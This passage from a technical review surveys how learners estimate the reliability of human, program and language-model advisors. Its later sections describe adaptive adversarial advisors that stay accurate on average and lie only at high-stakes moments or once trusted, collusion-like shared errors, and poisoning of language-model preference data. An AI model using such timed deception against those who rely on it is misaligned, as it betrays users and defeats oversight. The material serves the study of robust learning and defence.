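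MTIRL also stores the advisors' answers for each state and action. When the learner returns to the same pair, it recalculates the verdict using its latest trust scores, so earlier answers from an advisor who has since lost trust count for less. It asks the advisors again with a probability of 1 minus its confidence, and adds the new answers to the stored ones.

Guo and colleagues tested this review on a 10×10 grid with cliffs, using five advisors. When the advisors' average accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.9, learners with the review came closer to the best policy than learners that asked only once about each action. They also did better than learners that asked after every move, even though those learners asked about ten times as many questions. Asking after every move did not help because a new wrong verdict could replace an old correct one. At an average accuracy of 0.7, the group-trained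 learner came about 90% of the way to the best solution, while a learner with a single advisor came about 70% of the way.

*Multi-Advisor Sequential Decision-Making Without Ground Truth* (Guo, 2023) extends the method to questions with more than two options and to choosing which advisors are worth paying for. In tests that included combining handwritten-digit recognition programs, the extended method was up to 22% more accurate than Bayesian aggregation.

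### When advisors share a misconception

All these methods assume that advisors make their mistakes independently. Suppose Eve and Finn learned the task from the same faulty manual. Each has a C of 0.7, and they always give the same answer. Ana, with a C of 0.9, learned it elsewhere.

Eve and Finn agree with each other all the time, so the product of their w appears to be 1. Ana agrees with each of them 66% of the time, which gives products of 0.32. The agreement calculation then produces

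Ana: w² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 1 = 0.10, so C = 0.66

Eve and Finn: w² = 1 × 0.32 / 0.32 = 1, so C = 1

The learner estimates that the two advisors with the faulty manual are always right and that Ana is the least accurate of the three. If it acts on these estimates, it will be right 70% of the time instead of 90%. More labels will make it more confident in the estimates without correcting them.

Even a partial overlap is enough for the calculation to rank both Eve and Finn above Ana. They would agree 58% of the time if their errors were independent, and the calculation ranks them above Ana once they agree more than 66% of the time.

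Methods that check each advisor against reward are less vulnerable. Given a sound reward, Yamagata's single-advisor estimates would correctly settle near 0.7 for Eve and Finn, but the product rule would still count their shared opinion twice. Their two labels together would multiply the odds by 5.4, which is not enough to outweigh Ana's label, which multiplies them by 9. A third person with the same manual would raise the group's combined factor to 12.7 and outvote her. MTIRL has no reward to correct it, so it would keep raising the trust it assigns to a majority that shared the same errors.

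In *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) developed a method that models shared errors. They assume a hidden layer of sources between the truth and the advisors. Each advisor is a noisy copy of one source, and only the sources make independent mistakes. Eve and Finn would share a source, while Ana would have her own.

Their method detects the groups from the labels alone. If four advisors are independent, it doesn't matter how the learner splits them into two pairs: multiplying the covariances of the two pairs always gives the same result. When right and wrong answers are equally common, the covariance of two independent advisors' labels is the product of their w. Adding Ben, with a C of 0.8, to the other three gives

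- Ana–Eve and Ben–Finn: 0.32 × 0.24 = 0.077
- Ana–Finn and Ben–Eve: 0.32 × 0.24 = 0.077
- Ana–Ben and Eve–Finn: 0.48 × 1 = 0.48

The last result is too high, so either Ana and Ben or Eve and Finn must share errors. A fifth independent advisor would show which pair does, because every mismatch would then involve Eve and Finn. Jaffe and colleagues add up these mismatches for each pair of advisors and group together the pairs with high totals. Once the groups are known, standard methods for independent advisors can estimate the accuracies.

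They illustrated the problem with a competition to detect mutations in DNA, where more than 100 programs from different laboratories each made over 100,000 predictions. The true answers showed strong dependence within groups of programs, and the method found a similar pattern without using those answers. However, the theoretical guarantee applies only with more than three sources. If every advisor learned from the same faulty manual, the method would find no mismatch, because their labels would look exactly like those of independent advisors, with the manual's opinion in place of the truth.

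Recent tests of language models as judges suggest that shared errors are common in practice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models provides about as much information as two independent ones. Under a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth n/(1+(n−1)ρ) independent judges. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.3. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time and a majority vote 72.0%. The method did slightly better than voting on another dataset, AlphaNLI.

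Choosing judges from different developers did not solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a panel with one model from each of seven families was still worth only 1.93 votes, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. *CARE* (2026) models hidden influences on the judges' scores alongside true quality, and shows that ignoring those influences can bias the weights. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* argues that such methods will gain little if the correlations do not follow families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) adds that models may share training data as well as design, so their errors may not fit the classical assumptions.

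A more cautious approach drops the assumption of independence. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) considers every set of accuracies that is logically consistent with the observed answers, including those in which errors are correlated. This avoids false confidence, but agreement between advisors narrows the possibilities much less. For example, if Eve and Finn always agreed, they would have the same accuracy, but it could be any value.

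Checking a few moves with known answers can distinguish these possibilities. The agreement calculation rated Eve and Finn as perfect, so a single mistake would disprove that rating. Each is wrong 30% of the time, so finding a mistake takes a little over three checked moves on average.

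## Advisors who are right in some situations and wrong in others

Checking a handful of moves gives a fair picture of an advisor only if the advisor's mistakes are spread evenly across the task, and often they aren't. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz) gives the example of a teacher who does not know how far a robot's arm can bend. The teacher's feedback is good in most positions but favours impossible movements near the limits of the joints. Another of its examples is a camera system that recognises separate objects reliably but fails when two of them are close together.

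### Why one number misleads

Suppose two advisors both have a C of 0.8 on a board with 100 states. The first makes random errors everywhere, while the second is always right in 80 states and always wrong in the other 20. After each has labelled one move in every state 11 times, the majority of the first advisor's labels will be wrong in about one state. The majority of the second advisor's labels will be wrong in 20 states, however many labels it gives. Advise treats the two advisors identically, so in those 20 states each repeated label increases its confidence in the wrong label.

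Using a single C also wastes good advice. If a move is equally likely to be good or bad, a label from the first advisor provides about 0.28 bits of information. A learner that knew where the second advisor was wrong would get a full bit from every label, because it could reverse the labels in those states.

The average also depends on which states the learner visits. If bad advice keeps it in the 20 bad states for half of its moves, the advisor's measured accuracy will be 50%. Advise would then ignore the advisor in every state, including the 80 where every label is correct.

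### REPaIR

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues' algorithm, REPaIR (2020), evaluates each label by the rewards that followed. It sits between the advisor and an existing method such as Advise, and passes each label on, drops it or reverses it. It relies on the environment's reward being correct.

At the end of an episode, REPaIR adds up the reward and goes back over every move the learner made. For each state, action and label, it remembers the highest total from any episode in which they occurred. It then rescales this best return to a number x between 0 and 1:

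x = (best return for this move − lowest best return) / (highest best return − lowest best return)

Trust in a "right" label is x, and trust in a "wrong" label is 1 − x. REPaIR keeps a label if trust in it reaches an upper threshold, reverses it if trust is at or below a lower threshold, and discards it otherwise.

The simulated task was to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then end the task. Ending correctly earned 100 points, ending at any other time cost 10, and every other move cost 1. From empty bins, the best possible total is therefore 94. Suppose the lowest best return so far is −20. With the thresholds that the experimenters chose for policy shaping, 0.05 and 0.35, REPaIR would treat three moves as follows:

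| Move | Best return | x | If the label is "right" | If the label is "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the first object in bin one | 94 | 1.00 | Keep | Reverse |
| Take out an object that belongs there | 92 | 0.98 | Keep | Reverse |
| End the task one object short | −15 | 0.04 | Reverse | Keep |

REPaIR handles the first and last moves well, but it misjudges the removal of a correctly placed object. That move is a mistake, yet the learner loses only two points in total by making and undoing it, so its best return is almost as high as that of a perfect episode. REPaIR therefore turns the advisor's correct "wrong" into a "right". The formula can identify disastrous moves, but it cannot distinguish the best move from one that wastes a little time.

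With these thresholds, REPaIR passes on the same label whatever the advisor says when x is at least 0.95 or at most 0.05. This makes the method hard to mislead, but in those cases the learner gets back only its own record of past returns.

That record can be poor early in training. If every episode so far has failed, ending the task immediately has the highest return, −10. REPaIR would then turn any criticism of ending immediately into praise, until the learner succeeded and had a better return for comparison.

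### Results with REPaIR

In the simulation, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues gave correct feedback in a randomly chosen percentage of states and wrong feedback in the rest. They added REPaIR to control sharing, action biasing and policy shaping, with the trust parameter (p, w or C) always set to 0.8. They compared each combination with ten versions of the same method that did not use REPaIR and had trust settings ranging from almost none to almost complete. Each result is an average of 30 trials of 100 episodes.

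The table shows the number of the ten settings that REPaIR significantly beat, followed by the number that significantly beat REPaIR. The remaining settings did not differ significantly from REPaIR.

| States with correct feedback | Control sharing | Action biasing | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 5 / 4 |
| 20% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 1 | 6 / 0 |
| 40% | 8 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
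| 60% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 5 / 3 |
| 80% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 2 |
| 100% | 3 / 5 | 1 / 6 | 6 / 3 |

REPaIR helped most when 40% of states had correct feedback, which is where a single setting for the whole board is least useful. It often hurt performance when all the feedback was correct. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues explain this by noting that a learner with very high trust can take full advantage of perfect feedback. Reversing or discarding correct criticism of small detours probably also contributed.

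The paper reports that REPaIR matched or improved performance at 83% of feedback levels for control sharing and action biasing, and at all of them for policy shaping. It counts a level as a success if REPaIR did at least as well as most of the ten settings. At 60% and 80%, control sharing with REPaIR met that standard without significantly beating any of the ten. The settings include some that few designers would choose, such as a C of 0.01, so the comparison is with someone who sets trust at random. A designer with even a rough idea of the advisor's accuracy would be harder to beat.

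An unaided Q-learner is a harder baseline to beat. With REPaIR, policy shaping and action biasing outperformed it when at least 60% of states had correct feedback, while control sharing needed at least 80%. Below those levels, REPaIR limited the damage from bad advice but did not make the advice useful.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also tested REPaIR on a real robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup on a 4×4 grid. An object detector gave positive feedback for moves that brought the gripper closer to the cup and negative feedback for the rest. The gripper hid the cup completely in 25% of positions and partly in another 12.5%, so the detector's errors depended on the state. Over five runs of 40 episodes, the area under the learning curve averaged 1,788 with REPaIR, 1,680 for policy shaping with C at 0.8, and 1,027 with C at 0.2. The differences were not significant (p = 0.44), so although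 the method ran on a real robot, the test does not establish that it improves learning there.

### The best return in a random environment

Every move in the sorting simulation had a fixed result, which gives the best return a clear advantage over the average. The learner makes many random mistakes during training, and those that follow a good early move would lower that move's average return but not its best return.

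If moves have random results, a bad move can get a high best return by luck. Suppose a reckless shortcut reaches the goal one time in ten and otherwise ends in disaster. After 20 attempts, there is an 88% chance that it has worked at least once. Its best return is then as good as that of a safe route, and REPaIR starts turning correct warnings about it into praise. Later disasters don't correct this, because they can't lower the best return already recorded.

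A Q-value avoids both problems because it averages over the random results of a move but assumes good choices afterwards. But Q-values take longer to learn, especially when the only large reward comes at the end of an episode, whereas a single successful episode gives REPaIR usable information.

### LUNAA

Scherf, Turan and Koert, in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), adapted this idea to advisors who suggest actions. Their algorithm, LUNAA, calculates three scores between 0 and 1 for each suggestion in each state.

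The first score measures how often the advisor repeats its advice. Scherf and colleagues call it consistency, but it does not measure C. LUNAA keeps the last ten suggestions for a state, finds the share that named the current action, and rescales it so that 50% or less scores 0. An action named in nine of the ten suggestions scores 0.8. A first suggestion scores 1 because there are no earlier ones to contradict it.

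The second score is the rescaled best return from REPaIR. The third uses the advisor's behaviour, on the theory that people who are unsure take longer to answer and move their faces more. Only this score could identify a bad suggestion in the first episode.

Trust in the suggestion is the lowest of the three scores, so scores of 0.8, 0.95 and 0.3 give a trust of 0.3. The learner's confidence in its own policy rises steadily with the number of episodes. It rejects the suggestion with a probability equal to its own confidence or 1 minus trust, whichever is higher. With confidence at 0.1 and trust at 0.3, it would reject the suggestion 70% of the time.

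LUNAA takes the minimum of the scores, so one low score is enough to reject advice. This catches more bad advice but also rejects more good advice. If each score were wrongly low for 5% of correct suggestions, independently of the others, LUNAA would reject about 14% of them.

### One bad square

Scherf and colleagues first tested LUNAA on a board of 20 squares with a goal that added 100 points and fires that subtracted 100. For the first 20 episodes, a simulated advisor gave suggestions that were correct on every square except one. A learner that always followed this advice failed to learn the task.

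When the advisor named a random wrong action on the bad square, the learner needed only repeatability and past returns to converge faster than both a learner with no advice and one that reduced its trust everywhere on a fixed schedule.

When the advisor always named the same wrong action, "up", those two scores failed. The learner did no better than the one with the fixed schedule (p = 0.605), and both were slower than the learner without advice. An advisor who always makes the same mistake is perfectly repeatable, and one good episode can give a bad suggestion a high best return. The published pseudocode makes such a high return more likely because it records the suggestion before the learner decides whether to follow it. If the learner ignores "up" and reaches the goal another way, "up" is still credited with the return.

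Adding the behavioural score solved the problem in simulation, where the learner converged faster than all the others. But Scherf and colleagues had programmed the advisor to seem sure when it was right and unsure when it was wrong, with a 5% error rate. They then varied this rate. The learner still did better than one without advice when half of the correct suggestions seemed unsure, but it did worse when half of the wrong suggestions seemed confident. Behavioural cues can therefore be useful even if they make much of the good advice look doubtful, but they have to identify most of the bad advice.

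### Confident mistakes in a sorting task

To see what mistakes people make, Scherf and colleagues asked 28 people to help a robot arm sort objects into boxes. The correct box depended on an object's weight, which the robot could measure but the person could not. In the first experiment, the objects and the boxes' labels were coloured, and people sorted by colour even though it was irrelevant. They gave good advice about approaching and grasping objects, but much of their advice about boxes was wrong.

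Using only repeatability and past returns, LUNAA learned faster from recordings of this advice than the method with the fixed schedule. This seems to contradict the result from the board, since sorting by colour is also a systematic mistake. The results probably differ because the robot's states included an object's weight but not its colour, so a person who sorted strictly by colour would seem to give inconsistent advice about objects of the same weight. A sorting error also turned a reward of 10 into a loss of 10, which made bad advice easy to detect from the returns.

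Response times could have made matters worse. When people didn't know the results, they chose a box in a median of 1.60 seconds, compared with 1.81 seconds for their other advice. They were quicker with the advice they most often got wrong because they had no reason to doubt the colour rule. In a second round, they learned after each episode whether the robot had sorted correctly, and their advice about boxes became slower than their other advice.

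In the last experiment, people knew that weight mattered and could see what the objects contained, but didn't know the limits between light, medium and heavy. They took 1.17 seconds to choose a box for familiar objects and 2.56 seconds for unfamiliar ones, a large and statistically clear difference. However, the score that LUNAA calculated from these times had a median of 0.83 for unfamiliar objects and 1 for familiar ones. If the other scores were high, the learner would reject the typical suggestion about an unfamiliar object only 17% of the time. The experiment also shows that response times distinguish unfamiliar objects from familiar ones, but not that they distinguish wrong advice from right.

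Faces were less useful. Scherf and colleagues had to exclude seven bearded participants because their software could not read the faces accurately. Among the rest, median facial movement was slightly greater for unfamiliar objects (0.03) than for familiar ones (0.02). The resulting score rated most advice as certain and could not clearly separate the two groups.

### The extended version, LUNAA-TIP

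*Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis des vom BMFTR geförderten Vorhabens* (Koert, Kempf and colleagues, 2025), the final report of the German research project behind LUNAA, describes an extension called LUNAA-TIP. In LUNAA, the learner's confidence in its own policy depends only on the episode number, so the learner starts to overrule the advisor in all states at the same time, even those it has hardly visited. LUNAA-TIP estimates this confidence separately for each state, and the report compares five ways of doing so. In simulations, LUNAA-TIP learned faster than LUNAA.

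The extension also replaces the simple behavioural score with a classifier that detects uncertainty from facial movement, voice and response time. The final report describes the classifier as comparable to human observers in one place and more accurate in another. In robot experiments with 26 participants who sometimes gave poor advice, Koert and colleagues found the classifier's output a useful sign of unreliable advice. They also found LUNAA-TIP more robust to wrong advice than a version whose confidence in its own policy was the same in every state.

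The same project tried using people's facial reactions directly as a reward. The reactions correlated slightly with the learner's performance, but the team could not use them to build a stable learner. The researchers blame the complexity of facial behaviour and an experiment that did not engage people enough to produce consistent reactions.

A better detector of uncertainty would still have missed the colour rule, since the people who followed it were not uncertain.

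### The cost of separate estimates

Estimating an advisor's accuracy separately for each state takes many more checked labels. If it takes 12 to detect that an advisor is guessing, 100 states need 1,200. If the check is right only 70% of the time, the total rises to about 8,900. The labels also arrive unevenly across states. A learner that enters a state once every 50 episodes, and gets one checked label each time, needs 600 episodes to collect 12 there.

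A more basic difficulty, which Kessler Faulkner and colleagues point out, is that a learner cannot determine for certain which feedback was correct until it has learned the values of its actions, and by then it no longer needs to correct the feedback. An estimate of an advisor's accuracy in one state therefore tends to become accurate just as it stops being useful. Systems that can easily check answers, such as the one in *Verify Before You Distill*, are an exception.

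In most tasks, information about an advisor in one state is useful mainly because it helps the learner predict how accurate the advisor will be in other states. The simplest way to use it is to group similar states and estimate the advisor's accuracy once for each group. The robot looking for a cup could have one estimate for positions where its gripper blocks the camera and another for the rest, and 24 checked labels might then be enough for the whole grid.

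A state's own record can still adjust the estimate taken from its group, so the learner can detect exceptions without starting from nothing in every state. Suppose the detector was correct on 3 of 20 checked labels in blocked positions. Starting from Beta(1, 1), this gives an estimated accuracy of 0.18, which the learner can use at once in a blocked position it has never visited. If it gives the group's record the weight of ten labels, and the next four labels in the new position are correct, the estimate there rises to 0.42.

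Grouping states works only if the groups match the cause of the errors. If the advisor is always right in half of a group's states and always wrong in the other half, its average accuracy for the group is 0.5, which again misleads the learner. In the sorting task, separating the choice of box from everything else would have been a good division. Grouping states by the arm's position would have been less useful, because people's mistakes came from a false belief about the task.

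A learned model can find the relevant features itself. Feng and colleagues' BaRe-Mem, described earlier, does this for language models that consult one another. The classifier in CANDERE-COACH also generalises, but it predicts whether an action is right rather than whether the advisor is. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues suggested, as future work, that robots could learn similarities between states and apply patterns of error to moves they had not yet tried.

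### Advisors that report their own confidence

If an advisor reports how confident it is, the learner can estimate the advisor's accuracy for each confidence level instead of for each state. With five levels, 60 checked labels could replace 1,200.

Reported confidence helps only if it varies with correctness. An advisor with a C of 0.8 who always claims to be 80% sure is perfectly calibrated, but those claims don't help the learner find the 20 bad states. An advisor who claimed 99% in the good states and 90% in the bad ones would be badly calibrated but much more useful, because a few checks would show that the advice was wrong whenever the advisor claimed 90%.

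*Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested advice with a stated level of uncertainty on a board with holes and a goal. The advisor was a program with ideal knowledge of the board, and the experimenters set its uncertainty. Advised learners outperformed an unadvised one even at an uncertainty of 0.6, and also at 0.8 when the advisor commented on every square. They learned faster when uncertainty was lower. Since the advice was correct at every level, the experiment measures how much too much caution reduces the benefit of good advice. It does not test whether doubt helps a learner find mistakes.

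In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024) used BERT, an early language model that is small by current standards, as the advisor. The learner had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The experimenters trained BERT to name the best action from a written description of the state. Its advice was sometimes wrong, with an accuracy of 90% on the larger of two boards.

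BERT did not state its confidence in words. The system ran each description through the model several times with a random 10% of its units switched off, then averaged the resulting action probabilities. If the average is spread over several actions, its entropy H is high and the advice is uncertain. The learner then chose its action from a weighted average of the two policies:

P = (1 − H) · P_model + H · P_learner

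In one case, BERT advised the learner to turn towards a wall. H was 0.67, so the bad advice received a third of the weight. In another, a version of BERT that used a single pass with all its units switched on advised walking into a wall. H was 0.23, which would give the advice 77% of the weight. Because H depends only on the language model, the learner's experience can't reduce that share, and even after mastering the task it would still try to walk into the wall most of the time.

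Three measures show how well this confidence matched correctness on the larger board. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower values are better for both. The third measure is the share of wrong advice that had an uncertainty above 50%.

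| Method | Calibration error | Brier score | Wrong advice flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several passes, entropy | 0.15 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Single pass, entropy | 0.16 | 0.21 | 76% |
| Several passes, highest probability | 0.26 | 0.26 | 74% |
| Single pass, highest probability | 0.27 | 0.27 | 74% |

The system flagged 80% of wrong advice, but this measure ignores how much correct advice it also flagged. A system that was always unsure would score 100%. The Brier score counts both kinds of error, and 0.20 is not impressive. If BERT was right 90% of the time during the experiment, claiming 90% confidence every time would have scored 0.09. A constant claim that matched BERT's accuracy would score 0.20 only if that accuracy had fallen to about 72%. That could have happened, since learners reach states unlike those in the training data, but Shoaeinaeini and Harrison do not report the accuracy during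 learning.

Using several passes instead of one raised the area under the reward curve by less than 2%, from 4,240 to 4,319. The experimenters used the same random seed for every run, so a difference this small could be chance. The advice itself helped a great deal, since the unaided learner scored only 938. A learner whose trust in BERT fell steadily to zero over training scored 2,978. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison present this lower score as evidence for weighting advice by its uncertainty, but much of the gap may come from gradually discarding a good advisor. Testing a learner that gave BERT a constant weight would have helped to separate the two explanations.

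On the smaller board, calibration error and the Brier score were slightly better, at 0.14 and 0.19, but the system flagged only 75% of wrong advice and the learner received less reward. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison attribute this to greater overconfidence on the easier board. With one run on each board, the evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the earlier point that better average calibration does not necessarily make mistakes easier to find.

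The training data limits how widely the result applies. The experimenters trained BERT for the larger board on 21,500 states for which a program had already found the best action. A designer with such a program would not need BERT as an advisor.

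## Telling mistaken advisors from adversarial ones

BERT was wrong about parts of its board, and people sorted objects by colour because they didn't know that weight mattered. Neither error depended on how much the learner trusted the advice. But an advisor who wants the learner to fail can wait until the learner relies on their advice before misleading it.

Four types of wrong advisor differ in when their errors occur:

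- An advisor with random errors is equally likely to be wrong on every label, so the next label on the same move may correct the last.
- An advisor with an honest misconception gives the same wrong answer whenever the same situation comes up, and is reliable elsewhere.
- A fixed inverter always gives the opposite of the right answer.
- An adaptive adversary chooses each answer according to how much the learner trusts the advice and how much a mistake would cost.

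These definitions describe behaviour, not motive. A fixed inverter may be a saboteur or someone with reversed buttons.

### Learning to reverse an advisor

Once a learner has identified a fixed inverter, it can reverse the labels and lose nothing. The trust values of Hosseini and colleagues make this possible for pairwise preferences. If R is the total reward that their neural network predicts for a stretch of behaviour, and α is the trust in advisor k, the model is

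P(advisor k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(R(A) − R(B))))

Suppose A is better than B by 2. An advisor with a trust of 1 should prefer A 88% of the time, one with a trust of 0 half the time, and one with a trust of −1 only 12% of the time. If this last advisor picks B, the learner counts the answer as evidence for A.

During training, trust in an advisor rises when their answer agrees with the network's current prediction and falls when it contradicts it. Advisors who guess agree and disagree about equally often, so trust in them stays near zero and the training loss gives their answers little weight.

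The answers alone cannot determine the overall sign of the rewards and trust values, because reversing all of them leaves every probability unchanged, as with C and 1−C. In practice, the starting values determine the sign. Every advisor starts with a trust of 0.01, and the method rescales the trust values so that the largest is 1. The network therefore begins by treating all the advisors as reliable, and it tends to adopt the sign that fits the majority's answers. With three reliable advisors and one inverter, 75% of the answers are correct, so the network learns roughly the right reward. The inverter's answers contradict that reward, and its trust falls below zero.

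Hosseini and colleagues tested this mixture on two simulated robot-arm tasks and a running task. On the arm tasks, their method performed almost as well as a learner given the true reward, while standard training, which trusts every advisor equally, did badly. Two methods that filter or smooth suspicious labels usually fell in between. On the running task, the method beat these alternatives but fell short of the learner given the true reward, and its trust values were still changing when training ended. Its advantage was smaller when the fourth advisor guessed instead of inverting its answers, because random answers contain no information to recover.

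A walking task with five advisors shows how much the mixture matters. The table gives the final reward for different numbers of comparisons.

| Reliable | Guessing | Inverted | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 891 | 924 | 938 | 943 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 454 | 544 | 872 | 949 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 65 | 112 | 945 | 954 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 197 | 197 | 829 | 66 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 36 | 28 | 17 | 14 |

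Alongside three reliable advisors, two inverters did far more harm than two guessers at 500 comparisons, but slightly less at 5,000. This is consistent with a learner that needs time to identify inverters but can then use their answers.

With three inverters, the learner never recovered. Only 40% of the answers were correct, so the network probably learned the reversed reward and treated the two reliable advisors as the inverters, an error that more comparisons could only reinforce. The result for two reliable advisors, two guessers and one inverter is harder to explain. As in the mixture with two inverters, 60% of the answers were correct, yet the reward collapsed between 5,000 and 10,000 comparisons. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that early mistakes in the reward network can lead the learner to collect unhelpful data. They give no measure of variation for these figures, so chance may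 have contributed.

The learner in these experiments had no independent check on the advice. A few comparisons with known answers would have shown which direction was right, even with three inverters. The simulated inverters never changed their behaviour, and the method gives each advisor one trust value for all situations.

### An advisor who waits

An adaptive adversary can do great harm while remaining accurate on average. Suppose an advisor comments on 1,000 decisions. The learner loses 500 points for a mistake on any of ten high-stakes decisions and 1 point for a mistake on any other. If the learner follows all the advice, it loses about 1,200 points on average with an honest advisor who makes random errors and has a C of 0.8. It loses 5,000 points with an adversary who is wrong only on the ten high-stakes decisions and therefore has an accuracy of 99%.

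The adversary could also make its sabotage look like ordinary error by being wrong on all ten high-stakes decisions and matching the honest advisor's 80% accuracy on the other 990. Its average accuracy would be 79.2%. With a perfect check, the sequential test described earlier would need about 13,000 labels to tell this from 80%. If the test were applied only to the high-stakes decisions, it could reject a C of 0.8 after four wrong answers. But if the learner can check advice only by following it, it would lose 2,000 points on those four answers.

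An adversary also benefits from choosing when to lie. A learner that starts from Beta(1, 1) and sees 50 correct labels estimates C at 0.98. In Advise, one false "right" label then favours a bad move by 51 to 1 over an unlabelled one. If the learner later discovers that the label was false, its estimate falls only to 0.96.

*Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) analyses an adversarial advisor that reacts to how much the learner trusts it. The learner predicts yes-or-no outcomes by taking a weighted average of two advisors' answers, and updates the weights as Hedge does. One advisor is honest and right with probability μ. The other knows every outcome and the full history, including its own weight, and tries to maximise the learner's loss.

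Suppose μ is 0.8 and each mistake divides an advisor's weight by 4, after which the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. An honest advisor and a malicious one both start at 0.5. In one simple strategy, the malicious advisor lies whenever its weight is 0.5. If the honest advisor is right that time, the malicious advisor's weight falls to 0.2. The malicious advisor then tells the truth until the honest advisor makes a mistake, which returns both weights to 0.5, and then it lies again.

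In the long run, this advisor lies in 20% of rounds, so it is 80% accurate, the same as the honest advisor, and comparing their average accuracy could not identify the liar. The learner still loses 0.248 per round on average, compared with 0.2 if it had listened only to the honest advisor. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy can raise the long-run average loss above 1 − μ², or 0.36 here.

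The harm comes from the malicious advisor reacting to its weight. According to an earlier result they cite, a malicious advisor who must decide before the first round when to lie cannot raise the average loss above 1 − μ. Hiding the weight may therefore help, but an advisor who knows the update rule and sees the outcomes can calculate the weight.

A better defence is to reduce the learning rate over time. With a rate of √(8 ln 2 / t) in round t, the long-run average loss returns to 1 − μ whatever the malicious advisor does. The extra loss is at most about 38 over 1,000 rounds and 118 over 10,000. At the fixed rate, the simple strategy adds about 48 and 480. Reducing the rate conflicts with the earlier advice to discount old evidence so that the learner can follow changes in an honest advisor. But a learner that always responds strongly to the latest mistakes also lets a liar regain trust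 quickly.

Economists have studied the same incentive. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. That person can build a reputation by behaving reliably and, in some situations, then gain by exploiting it.

A learner can limit the damage from a bad advisor by using any new advisor only for minor decisions at first. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found support for this in a repeated game between an informed party and one who acts on the information. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the equilibrium that is best for both players starts with small stakes and raises them. A biased player has a reason to behave well while bigger decisions lie ahead, but the temptation to misbehave is greatest at the end. In their model, the hidden bias belongs to the player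 who receives the advice, so the result applies to advisors only by analogy.

### Evidence of deception

The patterns that suggest an adversary also have innocent explanations.

| Pattern | Adversarial explanation | Honest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is below 0.5 | The advisor reverses every answer | The buttons are the wrong way round |
| Errors fall on costly decisions | The advisor chooses the most harmful moments | Dangerous situations are rare, so the advisor has little experience of them |
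| Errors increase as trust rises | The advisor waits until the learner relies on the advice | The advisor gets tired, or pays less attention once the learner does well |
| Several advisors make the same errors | The advisors are working together | They learned from the same faulty manual |

To test whether errors that follow trust come from fatigue or malice, the learner can visibly rely less on the advisor at random times while still checking its answers. A tired advisor should be no more accurate at those times, whereas the malicious advisor in the example above would switch from always lying to always telling the truth. A more patient adversary could respond less sharply, and the learner would then need more checks.

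Shared errors are also detectable. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) looks for annotators whose answers depart from Dawid and Skene's model, and allows these annotators to depend on one another. The approach can in principle work with only K² honest annotators, where K is the number of possible answers, so four could be enough for yes-or-no questions. The paper assumes that adversaries see the questions but not the honest annotators' answers. Honest annotators who share a misconception would also depart from the model, so shared errors do not prove collusion.

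Sometimes no analysis of the labels can reveal the motive. In the sorting task, a saboteur who sorted by colour would give the same advice as a person who believed that colour mattered. In either case, the learner's best response is to stop using that advice about boxes, or to correct it if the errors are predictable.

If an advisor's errors stay the same, the learner only needs to know their pattern. Love and colleagues take this approach, using one reliability estimate for mistaken and malicious advisors alike. Motive matters when it helps predict how the advisor will respond to a change. If someone tells the advisor that weight determines the correct box, an honest advisor will probably improve, whereas a saboteur may start making errors elsewhere. Before relying on an advisor's past accuracy, the learner needs to know whether the advisor's errors would change once it did.

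### Worst-case guarantees

Most of the noise models described so far are average-case models, which assume that errors follow a known statistical pattern. Worst-case models limit how much of the data is wrong but let an attacker choose which part. In the earlier example of 100 states with 11 labels each, random errors in 20% of the labels made the majority wrong in about one state. If an attacker chose which 20% (220 labels) were wrong, the majority could be wrong in 36 states, because six wrong labels are enough to reverse the majority in a state.

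Data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, makes adversarial advisors a practical concern. Hosseini and colleagues cite work in which corrupting 5% of the preferences was enough to poison a language model's training.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) adds a separate shift δ to the log-odds of each comparison and assumes that most shifts are zero. If the log-odds for the better option are 2, an advisor normally prefers it 88% of the time, but a δ of −4 reduces this to 12%. The shift may represent a mistake or a deliberate attempt to mislead, and the model does not distinguish between them. Error rates can differ between labels, but corrupted labels must be fairly rare.

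*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) makes weaker assumptions about the errors. An attacker inspects a finished set of comparisons and changes up to a fraction ε of them in any way, including both the recorded behaviour and the preferences. The learner is given ε. The paper's simplest method alternates between fitting a reward model and setting aside the fraction ε of comparisons that fit worst, then uses a separate robust method to find a policy.

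The guarantees require rewards and transitions to be linear functions of d known features, and honest preferences to follow the same kind of logistic model as above. They also depend on coverage, which is how well the data represent the behaviour the learner might need to evaluate. For episodes of H steps, the bounds on lost reward grow as follows, ignoring constants and smaller factors:

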